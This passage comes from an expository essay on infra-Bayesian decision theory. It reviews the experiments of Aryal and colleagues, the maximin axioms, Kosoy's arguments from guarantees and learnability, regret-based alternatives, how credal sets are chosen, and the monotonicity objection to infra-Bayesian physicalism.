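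Aryal and colleagues motivate their work with worlds that none of the agent's hypotheses describe, but the trap bandit isn't such a world. Both the misinformed Bayesian and the infra-Bayesian agent have the true world among their hypotheses. The Bayesian gives it too little weight, but a single catastrophe corrects this, because a reward of −1,000 is impossible in a safe world. In Newcomb's problem, the agent knows everything about the setup from the start. Only the bandit with changing odds comes close to the motivating case, and the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't learn in it.

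The paper also concedes that its regret bounds "remain linear", so the agent's average loss per round need not shrink with experience. These bounds are not directly comparable with the √*T* bounds that Kosoy and others proved for robust bandits, because the benchmarks differ. The √*T* bounds compare the learner with the best guaranteed reward, while the experiments compare it with the best choice in the true environment. In the bandit with changing odds, the best guaranteed reward is 0.4 per round. The agent always earns at least that on average, so it has no regret by the theoretical benchmark. That benchmark ignores the reward the agent misses when arm 1 is better, which a designer may care about.

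None of the experiments isolates what infra-Bayesianism adds beyond other worst-case methods. Robust reinforcement learning, for instance, also chooses the policy with the best worst case. The new program differs mainly in its offsets and update rule, but these don't affect choices in the first three experiments. In the trap bandit, an agent that conditioned each distribution separately by Bayes' rule would also avoid the arm that seemed better. A better test would be a problem such as the three-colour urn, where an agent abandons its plan if it conditions each distribution separately but keeps it under the offset rule.

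Such a test needs an agent that observes something and then chooses, as do XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging in their usual form. Aryal and colleagues call multi-step decisions the most important extension of their program and say that some of the further work has begun. They leave open how to handle continuous states, large classes of hypotheses and function approximation, which most modern learners use to generalise from situations they have seen to new ones.

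## The dispute over deciding by the worst case

In the trap bandit, the maximin agent gave up almost 40 points of reward in nearly every safe world to protect itself from a catastrophe that could not happen there. Critics of infra-Bayesianism doubt that an agent should decide by the worst case at all. Although there are better arguments for the rule, it entered this line of research partly for convenience. *Minimax forecasting*, an early post on the grain of truth problem, chose plain minimax over the statistician Leonard Savage's rule of minimising worst-case regret because the mathematics was simpler.

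### Axioms for a cautious agent

In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions must choose by the maximin rule. They considered options that give a prize, or a lottery over prizes, in each possible state of the world. Informally, their conditions are:

- The agent can rank any two options, and its rankings are consistent with each other.
- No option is infinitely better or worse than another.
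- If one option is at least as good as another in every state, the agent likes it at least as much.
- The agent is not indifferent between all options.
- If the agent prefers one option to another, it still does after mixing both, in the same proportion, with the same *certain* prize.
- If the agent is indifferent between two options, it likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one.

An agent meets these conditions exactly when it has a utility function and a closed, convex set of probability distributions, and ranks options by their lowest expected utility over that set.

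The fifth condition is weaker than the independence axiom of ordinary expected utility theory. Under that axiom, mixing two options with the same third option never changes the preference between them, whereas the fifth condition requires this only when the third option is a certain prize. In the urn where the probability of red is between 0.3 and 0.45, a maximin agent is indifferent between a ticket on red and a certain 0.3 coins. If half of each is replaced with half a ticket on black, the first mixture pays 0.5 for certain, while the second guarantees only 0.15 + 0.275 = 0.425, so the agent prefers the first. Full independence would require the agent to stay indifferent, but the weaker condition allows it to value the first mixture as a hedge.

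A Bayesian also meets all six axioms, with a set that contains a single distribution, so the theorem doesn't show that a rational agent has to be cautious. The axioms also describe preferences at one moment, so they don't explain why a learning agent should use this rule.

### Guarantees and learnability

Kosoy's main argument for deciding by the worst case is that it lets a designer guarantee roughly a minimum average reward. If its hypotheses are learnable, a patient infra-Bayesian agent earns, on average, at least about the maximin value of any hypothesis that is true. The designer doesn't need to assign probabilities to anything a hypothesis leaves open. An agent that assumed the best case would have no such guarantee.

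Many other demands fit the same form. A designer might require that in every environment μ the agent's expected reward be at least some number *f*(μ), for example 0.6 if the right arm always gives a reward with probability 0.6 or more, and 0.5 otherwise. Kosoy argues that general infradistributions can express practically any demand of this kind. She also reports an unpublished theorem about a series of ever stricter demands. Under mild assumptions, there is a single infra-Bayesian hypothesis whose optimal policies are the ones that meet the strictest demand possible. If this is right, the maximin rule is a very flexible way to write down guarantees, though it doesn't help a designer choose one.

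Kosoy's other argument is that few decision rules may be compatible with learning. For a rule that scores each credal set, she calls a class of hypotheses learnable if a patient agent's score can approach the best possible score, whichever hypothesis is true. Some large classes are learnable under the maximin rule, such as processes with finitely many states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. Learning fails in general under a rule that adds up the worst cases for two different reward functions, because each worst case may come from a different distribution. Kosoy has left open which other rules allow learning. If no interesting ones did, she writes, this would justify maximin in a new way, since the classical axioms for decision rules do not involve learning.

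However, she already knows of one family that passes:

score = *t* × best case + (1 − *t*) × worst case

for any fixed *t* from 0 to 1. With *t* = 0 this is maximin, and with *t* = 1 it is pure optimism. So learnability alone can't single out the worst case, and Kosoy still needs the argument from guarantees to exclude the rest of the family. The maximin rule does have the most developed theory of learning, though *New paper infra-Bayesian decision estimation theory*, which announced Appel and Kosoy's general regret bounds, concedes that they are not quite as tight as the classical ones.

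### Strokes, meteors and small bets

The most common objection is that the worst case is usually irrelevant. One reader of the 2020 sequence pointed out that in the worst case he has a stroke in the next few seconds, and that he doesn't choose his plans by how well they would go if that happened.

Kosoy replied that an infra-Bayesian agent doesn't either, because it assumes the worst case only within each hypothesis. In her words, the theory "assumes the worst only of that which is not only unknown but unknowable". One of the agent's hypotheses puts an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent would learn that this hypothesis holds.

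An agent can therefore give weight to a cautious hypothesis and still take some risks. Suppose it can make 1,000 bets of one coin, at even odds, that the next bit in a sequence will be 1. Under one hypothesis, the bits may be anything. Under another, each bit is 1 with probability at least 0.6. The agent gives the two hypotheses equal weight. It could bet every time until it is 20 coins down, then stop for good. Under the first hypothesis, it loses at most 20 coins. Under the second, it gains at least 0.2 coins per bet on average, or about 200 in all, and has about a 0.03 per cent chance of ever having to stop. The weighted average is 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 20 = 90, compared with 0 for never betting. Appel likewise advised betting occasionally and stopping if you keep losing.

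Remote disasters work in a similar way. The doomsday meteor from earlier, with a weight of 5 per cent, had almost no influence because the agent could do almost nothing about it. An unavoidable "meteor of bliss" would have almost no influence for the same reason. Suppose the agent could build a shelter that raises its reward under the meteor hypothesis from 0 to 0.5. Like a Bayesian, the agent would calculate that this adds 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 to its score, so the shelter is worth building if it lowers the reward by less than about 0.026 under the hypotheses that hold the other 95 per cent of the weight.

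This answers the objection for any danger that has a hypothesis and a weight of its own. It doesn't help if the designer puts the danger and its absence into one set, as Aryal and colleagues did with the safe and risky worlds of the trap bandit. The agent then behaves as if the danger were certain, and it may never learn otherwise. A Bayesian agent can get stuck too, since AIXI will repeat one action forever if its prior makes every other action probably deadly. But a maximin designer can produce the same behaviour just by leaving a question open, without stating the prior that a Bayesian designer would need.

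### The hot stove

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* identifies a subtler problem, which is that a guaranteed minimum stops constraining the agent when things go well. The mathematician who wrote it spent a three-and-a-half-month research fellowship studying the theory under Kosoy's mentorship.

The post starts with an ordinary learner whose hypotheses are all bandits. Suppose action Y always gives a loss of 1 and action X a loss of 0. The agent could play Y for as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, then switch to X forever after the first exception. In any bandit the alternation soon breaks, so the regret is tiny, at most about 0.02 with a discount factor of 0.99. But if the real observations keep alternating, the agent plays the worse action forever.

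Sets of distributions can remove some of these failures. Suppose the agent loses 10 whenever it observes a 1, on top of the loss from its action. The real sequence has a 1 at every square-free position (a number that no square above 1 divides) and a 0 elsewhere, and the agent has a policy of playing Y whenever it sees this pattern. It loses about 7.08 per round, 6.08 from the observations and 1 from its actions. Much of this pattern is covered by a simple hypothesis, that every position divisible by 4 or 9 has a 0 and the others may have anything. Under this hypothesis, a sensible agent loses at most 6.67 per round, which happens if all the other positions have a 1. An agent with low regret under this hypothesis therefore can't have the policy of playing Y, even if none of its hypotheses describes the square-free numbers exactly.

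But if the agent's hypotheses are sets of bandits and the world alternates between 0 and 1, the agent may still play Y forever, losing 5 + 1 = 6 per round. A hypothesis that allows an adversary to produce this alternating sequence also allows an unbroken run of 1s, with a loss of 10. The agent is losing less than its guarantee allows, so the guarantee doesn't rule out this mistake.

The same thing can happen with a hot stove. Suppose an agent has learned that the stove burns its hand, and then the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket. If none of its hypotheses explains so much good luck, it could touch the stove and still do better than its hypotheses guarantee. The reviewer considered adding hypotheses that limit the agent's average loss from everything apart from the stove, but it is hard to choose the period for that average. Any fixed period would fail in an environment whose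 good and bad spells keep getting longer. Averaging over the agent's whole discounted life would make the hypothesis depend on γ, and then learnability breaks down. For instance, the stove might turn things to gold after burning the agent for half its life, and no agent could test that without losing too much.

Kosoy agreed that a regret bound doesn't forbid touching the stove. But she argued that a natural algorithm picks a hypothesis that is still plausible and follows its best policy, so it would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis recommended this. She looked for a stronger requirement that would rule out touching the stove and found this hard. Suppose observation *p* carries no loss and *q* a loss of 1, while action *a* carries no loss and *b* a loss of 0.1. For an agent that knows nothing about the environment, playing *b* whenever it has just seen *p*, and *a* otherwise,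 is as good in the worst case as always playing *a*, because an adversary would never show it *p*. It might even be the better policy, if *b* turned out to make *p* more likely. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior can never finish learning that the stove always burns, so it may have to touch the stove now and then.

The reviewer accepted that all agents must explore, but still found it strange that good weather could cancel a guarantee about a stove the agent already understands. The objection still stands because, although Kosoy's answer makes it plausible that good algorithms would behave sensibly, the regret theorems don't show that they would.

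### Minimising regret instead

An agent that minimises regret pays attention to the gains it might miss, so it is less pessimistic than a maximin agent. The best-developed rule of this kind for sets of probabilities comes from Halpern and Leung (2012), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*. They give each distribution in the set a weight between 0 and 1, with 1 for the most credible. After an observation, each weight is multiplied by the probability that its distribution gave to the observation, and the weights are then rescaled so that the highest is 1 again. The agent picks the option that minimises the largest value of

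weight × expected regret

where regret is the difference between what the agent gets and what the best available option would have paid.

Suppose the right arm pays one coin with a fixed probability of either 0.8 or 0.3, and the agent can instead take a guaranteed 0.5 coins. A maximin agent takes the guaranteed 0.5. The table shows expected regret before weighting.

| Option | If the arm pays with probability 0.8 | If it pays with probability 0.3 |
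|---|---|---|
| Certain 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| Right arm | 0.1 | 0.35 |

With both weights at 1, the worst case is 0.4 for the certain payment and 0.35 for the arm, so Halpern and Leung's agent pulls the arm. If it gets nothing, the weights become 0.29 and 1 and the worst cases become 0.15 and 0.35, so the agent switches to the certain payment. Without weights it would never switch, however often the arm failed, because conditioning on a result changes neither 0.8 nor 0.3. Halpern and Leung set out to solve this problem, and they also provide axioms for their rule, with and without updating.

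A well-known oddity of this rule, and of other regret rules, is that adding an option the agent doesn't want can change its choice between the others. Suppose a third option pays a coin exactly when the right arm would not. The worst-case regrets at the start are then 0.5 for the certain payment, 0.7 for the arm and 0.8 for the new option. The agent now takes the certain payment instead of the arm, although it has learned nothing. This can't happen to a maximin agent, because the lower expectation of each option doesn't depend on the others.

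Kosoy objects that minimising regret combines badly with learning. Its closest counterpart in learning theory is hindsight regret, which has the drawbacks described earlier in long decision processes and in Newcomb's problem. Even in bandits, she says, the comparison relies on an unstated assumption that the adversary's choices don't depend on what the agent does, and a predictor violates this assumption.

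This is a strong reason not to use hindsight regret over a long life among predictors. It has less force against Halpern and Leung's rule for single decisions. The two approaches also overlap. Halpern and Leung's weighted sets carry the same information as supracontributions that include at least one complete probability distribution, where a distribution's weight is the degree to which it belongs to the supracontribution. Kosoy has noted that one can rewrite minimax regret as maximin if the hypotheses may depend on the reward function. An infra-Bayesian learner also minimises regret across its hypotheses, though it uses the maximin rule within each one.

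### Who chooses the sets?

Critics of Bayesianism call the choice of a prior arbitrary, but a designer who uses sets of probability distributions has to choose which distributions to include, and that choice may seem just as arbitrary.

The designer can't avoid the choice by making the sets as wide as possible. Rinard's *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* argues against the view that someone with no evidence about a claim should spread their credence over the whole range from 0 to 1, partly because this makes learning from experience impossible in some cases. For example, if a set contains every possible bias of a coin, it still contains a bias of 0.001 towards heads after a thousand heads in a row, so the worst case for a bet on heads is no better than before the first toss. An infra-Bayesian agent can learn only if it also has narrower hypotheses, and the designer then has to choose both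 the sets and their weights.

A strange choice of prior weights can still mislead the agent. In an example from *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, the observations spell out a false promise in Morse code that taking a low-reward action for a while will bring a long reward. Another false promise then follows. If the agent's only likely explanation for Morse code is that such promises are true, it may keep obeying for a substantial part of its life. This can happen to both Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents, even if they follow the optimal policy for their priors. A prior that favours simple hypotheses might prevent it, but nobody has proved this.

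In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton responds to the general charge against imprecise probabilities by saying that exact numbers are no less arbitrary. For example, nobody believes the chance of rain is exactly 0.50496847. Once people accept that some beliefs should be imprecise, he argues, they can disagree only about how imprecise each one should be.

Kosoy has suggested a way to base the boundaries on facts. Frequentists define a probability as the limit of a frequency, but real frequencies may never settle. The credal set can then contain all the values that the frequency keeps returning to and everything between them. For the coin whose runs double in length, the share of heads swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever, so the set is the interval from 1/3 to 2/3. Unlike a single probability, a set can also be widened when its designer is unsure of a boundary,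 which lowers the guarantee but makes it more likely to be true. The charge of arbitrariness applies to both approaches, but erring toward a wider set does less harm.

A recent defence of imprecise belief goes further, claiming that some reasonable choices are impossible with a single distribution. Its example resembles Bob's bets against Omega. You know a coin's probability of heads is more than five percentage points away from 50%, but not in which direction. You may bet on heads, on tails, or on a fair twenty-sided die showing at least 12, which has a probability of 0.45. Whatever single probability you assign to heads, at least one side of the coin looks better than the die. The maximin rule recommends the die, which is the sensible choice if someone has rigged the coin against you.

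Readers objected that a Bayesian could believe the coin will land opposite to whatever she bets, and so choose the die. The reply was that her beliefs about the coin are probabilities given an action, which don't combine into one probability for how it will land. That is true, but many Bayesians already use such conditional probabilities to choose actions. As in Bob's case, she would also do better by tossing a fair coin to pick a side, unless the opponent can foresee the toss. The example shows that a belief may have to account for the agent's own choice, but sets of distributions are only one way to do this.

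### Knightian uncertainty or risk aversion

Another suspicion is that Knightian uncertainty is just risk aversion under a different name. The duality between sets and concave expectations seems to support this. Appel has said that one can interpret any risk aversion as radical uncertainty about part of the world, plus an assumption that this part will turn out badly.

A risk-averse person, in the usual sense, values each additional coin less than the one before. Such risk aversion can't explain the choices in Ellsberg's urn, because each bet there wins either a fixed prize or nothing, so how the person values amounts in between doesn't matter. Someone who prefers known odds to unknown ones, whichever colour they bet on, is averse to the missing information.

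It is harder to tell whether the caution comes from the agent's beliefs or from its attitude to uncertainty. In the earlier example of the urn of red and black balls, one agent might believe that the probability of red is between 0.3 and 0.45 and consider only the worst case. Another might believe that it is between 0.225 and 0.525 and give the worst case a weight of 3/4 and the best case 1/4. Both would value a ticket on red at 0.3 and one on black at 0.55, and they would agree about every other bet on the colour. Nobody could tell from these bets which agent is more pessimistic and which is more uncertain. The set of probabilities in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem is therefore unique only if the agent is already assumed to follow the maximin rule.

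This is a problem for economists who want to infer beliefs from behaviour, but it matters less to a designer, who starts with the sets and can ask whether the world satisfies them.

### A theory that cannot count harm

The mathematician who reviewed the theory in 2023 was mostly critical of it as a whole. The reviewer had expected the long formulas to solve more of the problems that motivated them, and found few results of the form "infra-Bayesian agents provably do this and AIXI does not". The reviewer also objected that the theory didn't address traps, and that a general prior would still be impossible to compute and slow to learn from, but thought the theory handled Newcomb-like problems well. The reviewer understood Kosoy to agree that there was no strong evidence yet that the approach would be especially fruitful. Later regret bounds answer part of this criticism.

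The reviewer also doubted that studying ideal agents would help anyone control real ones, and gave Napoleon as an example. He pursued goals and changed his mind when he saw new evidence, but the reviewer argued that a better theory of ideal decision-making would not have helped British generals predict him or his schoolteacher raise a more peaceful man. The reviewer expected the first dangerous AI systems to be no closer to the ideal than Napoleon was. Kosoy hopes, in part, that people will build AI systems on principles they understand, but the reviewer thought this unlikely to happen in time.

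The most serious objection concerns infra-Bayesian physicalism. A physicalist agent assigns value to the computations that the universe runs, including those that make up people's experiences, and mathematically, none of these values can be negative. More computation can therefore never make the world worse, which the reviewer calls the monotonicity principle. If such an agent could get an ice cream by creating a hell in which people suffer for aeons, it would accept, because the ice cream has some value and the suffering doesn't reduce the total.

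Kosoy regards this as a serious problem. The best answer the reviewer had heard from her is that the reachable universe is probably finite, so a hell would take up room that the agent could use for something good. This gives the agent a reason to avoid pointless torment, but not torment that helps it do more good elsewhere. If forced labour on Earth allowed the agent to reach more of the universe and fill it with happy lives, it would count only the gain. The reviewer concluded that this form of physicalism had failed, and would rather risk an AI that kills everyone than one that cannot recognise anything as worse than nothing.

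Infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning doesn't have this restriction as it stands. Its reward can be any bounded function of the history, so a designer can score a history full of suffering at 0, an empty one at 0.5 and a happy one at 1. The reviewer later argued that the monotonicity principle also follows in the standard theory, given one further assumption that seemed fairly natural. The objection still applies to physicalism. Kosoy says that her replies may be entirely wrong and the objections entirely right, and that working out the mathematics is the best way to find out.
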